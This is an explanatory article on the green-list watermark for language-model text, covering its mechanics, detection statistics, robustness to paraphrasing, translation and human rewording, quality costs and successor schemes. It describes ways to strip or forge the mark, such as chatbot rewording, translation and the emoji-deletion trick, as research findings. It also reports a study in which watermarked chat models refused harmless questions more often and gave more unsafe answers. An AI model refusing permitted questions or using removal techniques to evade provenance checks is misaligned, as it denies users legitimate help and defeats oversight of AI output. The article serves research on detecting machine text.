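# The green-list watermark for large language models (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023)

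## How does the green-list watermark mark text, and how is the mark detected?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the operator of a language model puts into the model's output so that a program can later recognise the text as the model's. In the green-list watermark, the operator's software sorts the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each word, then makes the green words a little more likely. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the right key can repeat it. Human writers don't know which words are green, so they use them about as often as chance predicts. To detect the watermark, a program counts the green words in a text and looks for more than chance predicts.

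*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), released in January 2023 by six researchers at the University of Maryland, introduced the method. The paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The awards committee found the method "simple and novel", according to ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards* page. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already described a keyed watermark in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He was developing it while on leave at OpenAI, where an engineer had built a working prototype. Kirchenbauer and colleagues knew of the lecture, but Aaronson had not yet published the details.

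Without a watermark, proving that a text came from a model means looking for traces of machine style. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this approach was becoming less effective as models improved, and that it put people with unusual prose, such as non-native speakers, at risk of false accusation. In *Watermarking for Generative Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Mantri and Wang (2026) still give much the same reason for preferring watermarks. Newer measurements go against the expectation that detection would keep getting harder. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts (the true positive rate). The false positive rate, the share of human texts that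 a detector wrongly flags, was about 0.01%.

Style detectors now work, so the case for watermarks rests on the different kind of evidence they provide. A style detector's error rate is measured on particular texts and can change on others. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of those may really have come from AI. A watermark requires the operator to take part, but because the operator plants the randomness, the false positive rate can be calculated (with one catch, described below).

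### How a model picks a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

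Entropy measures how much choice a model has in picking the next token. After "The quick brown" it has almost none, because "fox" has nearly all the probability. The opening of a standard loop in a computer program is similarly predictable. A person and a model would continue both in the same way, so nobody could tell from the continuation which of them wrote it, and adding a watermark would spoil the text.

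A related measure, perplexity, indicates how poorly a language model predicts a text. If every token came from ten equally likely candidates, the perplexity would be ten. Researchers often use a second, larger model to compute it as a rough measure of quality, assuming that awkward text is harder to predict.

The watermark also needs a hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. Mixing in a secret number, the key, makes the results unpredictable to anyone without the key.

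### Forbidding red tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a "hard" version, mainly because it is easy to analyse. The software hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into green and red halves. The model must then choose its next token from the green half. The split changes with the previous token, so a token that is red in one place can be green in another.

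Detection is very easy, even in a short social media post, because someone who writes without knowing the lists will choose a red token about half the time. The chance of avoiding red for T tokens in a row is 1 in 2^T, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens.

The hard rule, which forbids red-list tokens, can block the next token even when it is nearly certain. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If the hash of "Barack" puts "Obama" on the red list, the model can never write "Barack Obama" under that hash and key, because the list depends only on the previous token.

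### Favouring green tokens

The "soft" version, which is what people usually mean by the green-list watermark, replaces the ban with a nudge. It has two settings. Gamma (γ) is the share of the vocabulary that goes on the green list, and delta (δ) is the amount that the software adds to the logit of each green token. One step runs as follows:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a logit for every token.
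2. The software hashes the previous token and seeds a random number generator with the result.
3. The generator assigns a share γ of the vocabulary to the green list and the rest to the red list.
4. The software adds δ to every green logit, leaves the red logits alone and applies the softmax.
5. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The private form of the method adds a secret key to the hash in the second step. It can also hash several preceding tokens instead of one. The number of tokens hashed is called the context width, h.

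*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives an equivalent rule for the fourth step that is easier to calculate with. The rule multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.39.

For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and the green tokens together hold half the probability at a step where many tokens are plausible. The watermark raises their combined weight from 0.5 to 3.69, while the red tokens' weight stays at 0.5. After rescaling, the green tokens hold 3.69 / 4.19, or 88%, of the probability. The next token is very likely to be green, but the model can still choose from thousands of green tokens, and their probabilities relative to one another are unchanged.

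When the model has hardly any choice and a single red token such as "Obama" has a 99% probability, the model will usually still write the name. In the worst case, all of the remaining 1% is green and the watermark raises its weight to 0.074. The red token's probability then falls to 0.99 / 1.064, or about 93%. If only half of the remainder is green, it falls to 96%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues say the soft rule has almost no effect when one word is clearly best. That is a bit generous for a word with a probability of 99%, because in the worst case the chance of some other word rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 14. The description fits better as the probability approaches 100%. For example, a red token at 99.99% drops only to 99.93%.

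### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and checks whether the token that actually follows is green. It then compares the count with what unmarked text would give. If the writer knew nothing of the lists, each token is green with probability γ, like the toss of a weighted coin. Among T tokens one expects γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). Writing G for the number of green tokens found, the test statistic is

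z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This z-score is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. Its formula does not include δ.

The paper's opening example is a 36-token passage generated by a model with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The passage has 28 green tokens, while 9 would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.60, so z = (28 − 9) / 2.60 ≈ 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4). An unmarked 56-token passage from the same model scored 0.31, as expected for text written without the lists.

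Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly set the detector to call a text watermarked when z is above 4. Under the bell curve, a value that high turns up by chance about 3 times in 100,000, which is the nominal false positive rate. The true rate can differ, partly because the bell curve only approximates a count of coin tosses, and does so worst in short texts with a small γ. For 36 tokens and γ = 0.25, the exact chance of passing the threshold is nearer 9 in 100,000. The correction is much larger for the 28-token example, where the chance rises from the printed 6 in 100 trillion to about 5 in 100 billion. Neither correction would change a verdict, but the tiny probabilities that accompany high z-scores are best read only as "very small".

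Repetition is the more serious problem. The formula treats every token as an independent coin toss, but the hash produces the same result whenever a pair of tokens recurs. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one toss. Mantri and Wang count false alarms on repetitive text among the scheme's main faults. To fix this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed scoring each pair only once. The documentation of their code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *lm-watermarking* page, says to always do this because the probabilities are misleading otherwise.

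Raising the detection threshold mistakenly flags fewer human texts but misses more marked ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

### How many green tokens to expect

The false positive rate depends only on text that nobody marked. Whether the detector finds marked text depends on how many green tokens the watermark manages to add, and that depends on entropy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed a version of entropy that drops when one or a few tokens dominate, and defined what they call spike entropy. For a step at which the tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

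S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. With α standing for e^δ, m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ). For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 this gives m = 0.76. Spike entropy then runs from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost exactly 1, when all tokens are equally likely.

Their theorem says that if the average spike entropy over a text of T tokens is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

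T × S* × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ).

The last factor is the share of the probability that green tokens reach when they start with a share γ, which was 0.88 in the worked step above. Spike entropy lowers that figure for steps with less choice.

The bound can be derived one token at a time. A token with probability p is green with probability γ. If it is green, the watermark raises its probability to αp / (1 + (α − 1)G), where G is the total green probability. In that case, G averages at most p + γ(1 − p), which is the token's own probability plus a share γ of the rest. Replacing G with this value gives a lower bound on the token's average probability when green, because the average of 1/x is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of x. Summing over all tokens gives the theorem.

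For simplicity, the table assumes a model that has the same kind of choice at every step. It compares the theorem's minimum with the exact average for 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

| Choice at every step | Spike entropy | Theorem's minimum | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0.57 | 100 | 100 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.72 | 128 | 138 |
| Three equally likely tokens | 0.80 | 140 | 154 |
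| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.93 | 164 | 172 |
| The whole vocabulary, equally likely | 1.00 | 176 | 176 |

The watermark has no effect in the top row, where the detector cannot distinguish the text from human text, and has its full effect in the bottom row.

Real text falls in between. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to generate about 500 continuations of news-like web text, each about 200 tokens long. The average spike entropy was 0.807, about the same as if every token were chosen from three equally likely options. For that value, the theorem's lower bound is 142 green tokens on average, and the texts averaged 159.5. Most of the gap is probably due to the bound being loose, since the exact average for three equally likely tokens is 154. Chance alone would give 100, and a z-score of 4 requires about 128 green tokens.

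The theorem also limits the standard deviation of the green-token count, here to at most 6.4 tokens. The threshold is therefore a little over two standard deviations below even the pessimistic expected count of 142. From this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that the detector should catch at least 98.6% of such texts.

That figure is for texts of average entropy, and the watermark is harder to detect in low-entropy text. For example, one prompt in the paper came from a report on a football club. With or without the watermark, the model continued it with a near copy of the original article, which it had evidently memorised. The watermarked text had a spike entropy of 0.58, close to the minimum, and a z-score of −1.13, which means it contained slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. The theorem also applies to such a text, but the expected number of green tokens it guarantees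 is barely above the chance level.

### What the detector needs

To rebuild the green lists, a detector needs exactly the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), hash, random number generator, key (if there is one) and γ that were used to mark the text. For instance, according to the code's documentation, the random number generator differs between graphics processors and ordinary processors, so a detector running on a different kind of processor from the one that marked the text would rebuild the wrong lists.

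Detecting the watermark does not require the model. It does not require the prompt either, because each green list depends only on nearby tokens, and a long enough excerpt of the text is sufficient. The test takes little compute because it involves only hashing and counting, with no neural network to run. Hugging Face's *Generation features* guide, for a widely used programming library that includes the method, also notes that detection does not need a separate classifier.

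The detection formula doesn't include δ either, so an operator can change the strength of the mark without changing the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using different values of δ for prose and program code, or turning the watermark on only for users who behave suspiciously.

In principle, a company could keep its model secret and still let a school or a social media platform run the test. In what the paper calls public mode, anyone can run it. But anyone who can compute the green lists can also see which words to swap to remove the mark, or which to choose to add it to text that no model wrote. The published code has a default key, 15485863 (the millionth prime number), and its documentation advises against reusing it in a real deployment.

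The alternative is private mode, where the operator keeps the key and runs the detector as a service. An attacker can still submit one version of a text after another and keep whichever scores lowest, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues say the operator would have to watch for repeated queries with small variations. OpenAI had a similar worry about its own watermark. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said the simplest arrangement would be a web page where people paste in a text, but that the company had been "leery" of it from the start because attackers could use it too.

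The difficulty arises because the same key is used both to make the mark and to find it. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a private key for marking and a public key for checking. To do this, it embeds a cryptographic signature in the text rather than counting words.

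## How reliably is the mark found, before and after the text is edited?

On unedited text, the detector finds the mark nearly every time if the text is long enough and the model often had several plausible next words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 200-token news continuations from OPT-1.3B, about 500 for each setting. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts. Halving δ to 1 cut that to 76.7%.

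Low entropy explains the misses at δ = 2. When the team set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 that remained. Some low-scoring texts were near copies of articles the model had memorised, like the football report in the previous section. Others followed a template. One continued a feed of ice hockey updates, full of statistics and times in a fixed format, and scored only 2.40.

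The mark is harder to detect in text from chat models. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, used Guanaco-7B, a chat version of the open model LLaMA, to answer everyday prompts. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the detector found the mark in 41% of the answers at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With the same γ and δ but a slightly looser threshold, it had found the mark in 99.4% of the OPT texts. Raising δ to 4 increased the detection rate for the chat answers to 88%.

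Length explains part of the gap, since the chat answers averaged only about 150 scorable tokens. Entropy probably matters too. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024) reports that a chat version of LLaMA generally produced a weaker mark than LLaMA itself. Program code and legal text also scored low. Short answers to trivia questions had average z-scores between about 0.5 and 1.3, far too low for the mark to be detected.

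### False alarms on human text

The 2023 tables show no false positives among 500 human texts, but that sample is too small to test a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 unmarked passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and tested each with ten keys, for a million tests at each context width. The plain z-test produced far more false positives than its formula predicts.

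Repeated phrases caused much of the excess. One article about a genus of thrips contained a long run of line breaks. If a line break happens to be green when it follows another, nearly the whole run counts as green. Under the formula, the odds of that article's score were 1 in 10²¹.

Longer sequences repeat less often, so hashing more tokens brought the measured false positive rate closer to the calculated one. But Fernandez and colleagues estimate that the context width, the number of tokens hashed, would have to be far above 8 to give reliable probabilities. Counting each repeated sequence only once and replacing the bell curve with exact probabilities worked better. With both changes, the measured rates matched the calculated ones at every context width except zero, where the measured rate was still slightly too high.

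Counting each repeated phrase only once can also help the detector find marked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that repeated phrases tend to have low entropy, so a model often has to repeat them even when they contain red tokens.

### Rewriting by another model

For the 2024 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues marked text from LLaMA-7B with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and a context width of 1. They then had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrite it. Before rewriting, the detector's AUC was above 0.999. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that started at about 600. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, and cut the longer texts to about 300 tokens.

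Part of the mark survives paraphrasing because a paraphrase reuses names, long words and whole phrases from the original. A green token remains green when both it and its context are unchanged.

An AUC of 0.85 is less useful than it sounds because the measure averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a large share of human texts. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 means that the average rewritten text has a z-score of about 1.5. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then catch about 20% of such texts, and one with the usual threshold of z = 4 would catch fewer than 1%.

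Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tested the green-list watermark on 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B. With a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked English texts, the detector caught 99.9% of the marked texts before editing and 19.9% after OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had reworded them. After translation, which replaces nearly every token, it caught 2.7% of the German texts and 1.9% of the French ones. These rates are only slightly above the 1% expected from false positives, though the false positive rate for translated text may differ from 1%.

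*AliMark*, another 2026 paper, reports even weaker detection in rewritten English. On 12-sentence texts from the small model Gemma-3-1B, the AUC fell from 1 to between 0.56 and 0.63 across four paraphrasers. Two of them, Dipper and GPT-3.5, had left the AUC above 0.85 in the earlier test. The experiments used different models and text lengths, so it is unclear why the results differ so much. Both 2026 papers propose rival watermarks and use the green-list method as a baseline. Their paraphrasers all date from 2024 or earlier, so neither paper measures how much of the mark would survive a rewrite by a current model.

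### Why longer texts help

Rewriting usually leaves slightly more green tokens than chance would, and a small excess becomes clear in a long enough text. Suppose the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), so that ε is the relative excess over chance. A text of T tokens then has γεT more green tokens than expected. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(Tγ(1 − γ)), gives the average z-score:

z = ε√(Tγ / (1 − γ)).

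The excess grows in proportion to T but the standard deviation only as its square root, so the score keeps rising. Solving for T gives the length at which the average text reaches a threshold z:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, detection requires 48/ε² tokens, where ε is the excess fraction of green tokens divided by γ. If 35% of the tokens are still green after rewriting, ε is 0.4 and detection requires 300 tokens. If only 30% are green, ε is 0.2 and it requires 1,200, because halving the excess quadruples the required length.

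At these lengths only about half of the texts pass, since the other half score below average. Catching roughly 97% of them requires an average score of about 6, and therefore 2.25 times as many tokens, or 675 and 2,700 in the two examples. Schäfer and colleagues' reworded texts, which average a score of about 1.5 at 200 tokens, would need about 1,400 tokens for half of them to reach z = 4. The formula also assumes that some excess of green tokens remains, so if a rewrite lowers their share to γ, no length is enough.

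### Rewriting by people

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked fourteen computer science graduate students to try to remove the mark by rewording marked answers without AI tools. The three most successful got $100 gift cards. On average, the detector could still recognise the mark from about 800 tokens, or 500 words, of their text at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

The students differed a lot in how much they weakened the mark. Two barely weakened it, and the detector recognised their text after about 250 tokens. Another paraphrased strongly but did not submit enough text for the detector to reach the threshold.

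The students also started with unusually strongly marked text, because the researchers set δ to 4 and chose only answers with a z-score above 9. The 800 tokens are a running total over all the passages that one person rewrote. The researchers asked the model for answers of 200 to 300 words, so detection took, on average, about two rewritten answers from the same person. A teacher with one short essay would usually have less text to test.

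### How many preceding tokens to hash

Hashing more of the preceding tokens makes the green lists harder for outsiders to work out, because there are many more possible contexts. It also makes the mark more fragile, because if each list depends on the previous h tokens, changing one token changes the lists for the next h positions.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how much more text detection needs when an editor replaces a share r of the tokens at random. A position keeps its mark only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, which has probability (1 − r)^(h+1). The excess of green tokens is multiplied by this probability, so by the length formula the text must be 1/(1 − r)^(2(h+1)) times as long. The detector cannot identify which positions survived, so the damaged ones add noise. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation of a different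 watermark, treating the edited text as a shorter marked text ignored this noise and overstated the tolerable amount of editing by a factor of nearly two.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect by randomly replacing 30% of the tokens in their chat answers. The table shows their detection rates, for δ = 4 and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, next to the calculated loss.

| Context width | Calculated excess left | Calculated length needed | Detected before | Detected after |
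|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2 times | 70% | 39% |
| 1 | 49% | 4 times | 88% | 58% |
| 4 | 17% | 35 times | 88% | 14% |

With a context width of 0, every position uses the same green list. Editing reduces detection the least in this setting, but detection is lower before editing, partly because the detector counts each distinct token only once and so has fewer tokens to score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for a rule that could use a wide context without becoming so fragile. In the 2024 paper, they call the original rule, which hashes only the previous token, LeftHash. Their alternative, SelfHash, hashes each of four preceding tokens separately and uses only the smallest result, so only one of the four influences the list. If an editor changes two of them, the smallest result still has an even chance of staying the same.

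SelfHash also includes the candidate for the next token in the hash. For each of the 40 or so most likely candidates, the software builds the green list that the candidate would produce and adds δ if the candidate is on it. The SelfHash mark survived rewriting by GPT-3.5 better than the LeftHash mark did, and the marked text was about as varied.

### Marked passages inside human text

Someone may also paste a marked paragraph into a longer text of their own, and the unmarked tokens lower the z-score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two conflicting AUCs for 600-token documents in which a quarter of the tokens are marked: above 0.95 in the introduction of the 2024 paper and below 0.85 in its results section. They do not say in either passage which detector they used.

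The choice of detector probably does not explain the difference, because the main detectors performed about equally well in the paper's appendix when a quarter of the text was marked. A rough calculation suggests an error in the results section. If the model always chooses among three equally likely tokens, 48% of its tokens are green at γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The plain z-test then has an AUC of about 0.99 for a 600-token document with a quarter marked, and about 0.82 with a tenth marked. For 200-token documents, the calculation gives 0.90 with a quarter marked and 0.70 with a tenth, while the results section reports an AUC below 0.7. The lower reported AUCs therefore fit documents with only a tenth marked, which the researchers also tested.

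WinMax is a detector designed for documents in which only part of the text is watermarked. It computes the z-score of every continuous stretch of the text and keeps the highest. When only a tenth of the text was watermarked, WinMax clearly outperformed the plain z-test.

WinMax needs its own threshold because it searches so many stretches that some will score high by luck. A 600-token text contains about 180,000 of them. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row already have a z-score of 4.2, and about one in ten human texts of that length contains such a run by chance. The researchers therefore ran WinMax on unmarked text and set the threshold to give the false positive rate they wanted. WinMax still separates marked from human text less well than the plain test when the text is short.

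Scoring stretches of a text separately also helps with paraphrases, which tend to change some parts more than others. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) describes a classifier trained on the scores of many windows and on how those scores change when a model paraphrases the text again. Its AUC was 0.91 on 1,500-token texts that had already been paraphrased eight times. This is a large gain from changing only the detector, but AUC does not measure how many texts the classifier would catch at a very low false positive rate.

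### Comparison with other detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with three other detection methods on passages of about 1,000 tokens. In retrieval, the operator stores everything the model generates and searches it for a match. RADAR is a classifier trained to recognise machine text even after paraphrasing. DetectGPT checks whether small changes to a text make it less probable under a language model, as they tend to do with machine text.

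When GPT-3.5 or Dipper had rewritten the text, retrieval detected it at least as well as the watermark did, and RADAR did reasonably well. The watermark outperformed the other methods when a marked passage was placed inside human text. Retrieval and RADAR score the document as a whole, so they become less able to detect the passage as the surrounding human text grows, while WinMax can still find it. DetectGPT performed worst throughout, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

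RADAR was at a disadvantage because it reads at most 512 tokens and its developers had trained it on a different model's text. But repeated paraphrasing badly hurts such classifiers. In Mansouri and colleagues' tests, eight rounds of paraphrasing lowered the AUC of RADAR and two other learned detectors from 0.91–0.96 to 0.41–0.44, which is worse than guessing. The 2024 comparison also predates current commercial detectors such as Pangram 4.1, so it doesn't show whether a watermark would beat them on edited text.

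### Determined attackers and ordinary reuse

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must get harder as models write more like people. They proved that no detector can have an AUC above 1/2 + d − d²/2, where d is the distance between the distributions of human and machine text. d runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At d = 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.595.

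Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that a watermark creates a difference on purpose. Most prompts have many good answers, so even a model that imitated people perfectly could favour a subset of them that only someone with the key can identify. Small differences like this add up over a long text. This reply works well for unedited text, but it does not help if an editor removes the difference.

A 2024 proof, which Delbianco and colleagues summarise, shows that an adversary can remove any watermark while preserving the text's quality if they can judge quality and have a suitable way to vary the text. Researchers have also forged watermarks, and Schäfer and colleagues count forgery among the risks of deploying watermarks.

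Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that a motivated attacker can break the mark. They claim only that it is reliable in ordinary reuse, where nobody is trying to remove it. They argue that with a watermark, someone has to make an effort to hide machine text that would otherwise mostly go undetected.

The 2026 results weaken even this narrower claim, because the effort can be very small. Asking a chatbot to reword or translate a 200-token passage, which is ordinary reuse, usually leaves too little of the mark to detect. The claim holds up better for long texts that people copy or lightly edit. In a test from the original 2023 paper, a small language model replaced 10% of the words in 200-token texts, and the AUC fell by only 0.01.

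How much a missed text matters depends on what the detector is used for. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using the mark to trace how machine text spreads online and to keep it out of future training data, where an imperfect detector still helps. They are more wary of using it in classrooms, where a false accusation does serious harm and catching a student does little for anyone's learning.

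## What does the watermark cost in quality, and how have later schemes changed it?

A larger boost δ makes the watermark easier to detect, but it also pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen. This does little harm when many tokens are equally good, because the replacement is just as good, or when one token is nearly certain, because the boost rarely changes the choice. Most of the damage happens in between, when the model has a clear favourite and the boost makes it pick a worse alternative more often.

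The table shows this for a step with only two possible tokens. A fair coin flip determines whether each one is green, and δ is 2. The last column gives the rise in perplexity under the unmarked model.

| Favourite's probability | Average after the boost | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 65% | 5% |
| 90% | 83% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 1% |

Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, measured the effect on real text. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, continue 500 web passages and used a larger model to compute the perplexity, which was about 5.4 without a watermark. The next table shows the increase in perplexity over that baseline and the average z-score, for a context width of 1.

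| δ | Increase, γ = 0.25 | z-score, γ = 0.25 | Increase, γ = 0.5 | z-score, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 6.9 | 0.98 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.91 | 15.5 | 4.01 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.63 | 11.8 |

At δ = 2, perplexity rises by about 20–25%. At δ = 5 it roughly doubles, and raising δ from 5 to 10 increases it much further while improving detection only a little.

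Perplexity is only a rough measure of an answer's quality. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on nine tasks, with γ and δ tuned so that the detector caught about 95% of the marked answers. The watermark lowered the average score of Llama2-7B-chat from 28.3 to 10.7 and that of InternLM-7B from 23.3 to 6.5. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time without the watermark and 0.6% of the time with it.

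The tuning probably explains much of this collapse. In three of the nine tasks, the reference answer averages fewer than three tokens. With γ = 0.25, even an all-green text needs at least six tokens to reach z = 4. Catching 95% of answers across such tasks takes a far stronger boost than usual, and the search included values of δ up to 15. An operator who uses δ = 2 and accepts that short answers will go undetected should lose much less quality.

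Even δ = 2 may affect how a model handles sensitive questions. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested four small chat models trained to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests. All four scored lower on a truthfulness test with the green-list watermark. Phi-3-Mini also refused 14.2% more harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, while Qwen2-7B refused 7.0% fewer but gave 1.2% more unsafe answers. Generating two to four watermarked answers and using another model to choose the best one largely undid the damage, but generation took two to four times as much computation.

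### Changing which tokens are green

The simplest variant, Unigram, uses one green list for the whole text (a context width of 0). Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, prove that it withstands twice as many edits as the original scheme, because replacing a token no longer affects the green list at the next position. Unigram also survives if a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. In the original scheme, deleting the emojis removes the tokens that determined the words' green lists.

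However, a fixed list is easier to learn, because someone who collects enough marked text can look for words that appear unusually often. Zhao and colleagues argue that turning such guesses into a working attack is hard in practice, and that the operator can change the list from time to time.

Repetition can also cause more false alarms, because a frequent word such as "the" may be green wherever it appears. In Tu and colleagues' tests on long-form questions, Zhao and colleagues' scheme wrongly flagged 7.5% of unmarked texts in the Llama runs but none in the InternLM runs. The two models have different vocabularies, so the difference may be due to which common words happened to be green for each.

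Watermarking can break program code by replacing the only correct token. SWEET (Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduces this risk by marking only the tokens at high-entropy steps, and its detector counts only those tokens. The detector must run a language model to estimate the entropy, which the original method avoids. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar filter when detecting marks in text that a model had reworded. The filter helped only modestly, and code remained hard to mark because it has to stay correct.

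Multi-bit versions carry a short message, such as the model's version. In one method, the message determines which of several vocabulary splits the software uses. *BiMark* (2025) builds on the green list in this way, and *MirrorMark* (2026) extends the idea to schemes that choose tokens differently.

### Choosing tokens without changing their average odds

A distortion-free watermark avoids the shift in token probabilities shown in the first table. The model's choices still depend on the key, but each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys.

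Aaronson's method does this with the Gumbel trick, a known way of drawing random samples. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose token A has a probability of 90% and token B has 10%. If A's number is 0.5, A scores 0.46. B would score only 0.35 with a number of 0.9, but with 0.95 it would score 0.60 and be picked. Over all possible values of both numbers, B is picked exactly 10% of the time.

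The detector recomputes r for each token and adds up log(1/(1 − r)), which is large when r is close to 1. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text averages more. The drawback, as Verma and colleagues note, is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer.

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, uses a knockout tournament instead. With three rounds, one step works as follows:

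1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key.
2. The result gives every token in the vocabulary three separate scores of 0 or 1. This amounts to three independent colourings, with 1 as green and 0 as red.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one that is green in the first colouring wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
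5. The four winners meet in new pairs under the second colouring, and the last two meet under the third. The final winner is the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds. That would take more than a billion candidates, but a program can calculate the winner's probabilities directly.

For the A and B example, the table compares A's probability of being chosen after a green-list boost of δ = 2 with its probability after a single round between two candidates.

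| Colours | How often | A after the boost | A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 1/2 | 90% | 90% |
| A green, B red | 1/4 | 98.5% | 99% |
| A red, B green | 1/4 | 54.9% | 81% |
| Average | | 83.4% | 90% |

When only A is green, A loses the round only if both candidates are B, which happens 1% of the time. When only B is green, A wins only if both candidates are A, which happens 81% of the time. A's probability therefore rises 9 points in the first case and falls 9 in the second, so the changes cancel. With the boost, A can gain at most 10 points but loses 35.

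*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the general rule for one round. The software multiplies each token's probability by 1 + g − G, where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. Both g and G average one half, so the multiplier averages 1 and the token's average probability does not change. The same is true of every later round, so the average stays the same for any number of rounds.

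This weakens the signal. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the winner of a round is green with an average probability of ¾ − ¼Σp², where the sum runs over all tokens. In the example that is 54.5%, compared with 60.9% for the boost. Even with unlimited choice, the probability for one round cannot exceed 75%. SynthID-Text makes up for this by giving the detector 30 colourings to count instead of one.

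But each round uses up some of the entropy, leaving less for later rounds. In the example, the expected green share falls from 54.5% in the first round to 54.3% in the second. Chen and colleagues found that weaker rounds work better. They mixed 20% of the incoming probabilities back in after every round, which keeps the scheme distortion-free. On 150-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B, detection rose from 68.3% to 74.5% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

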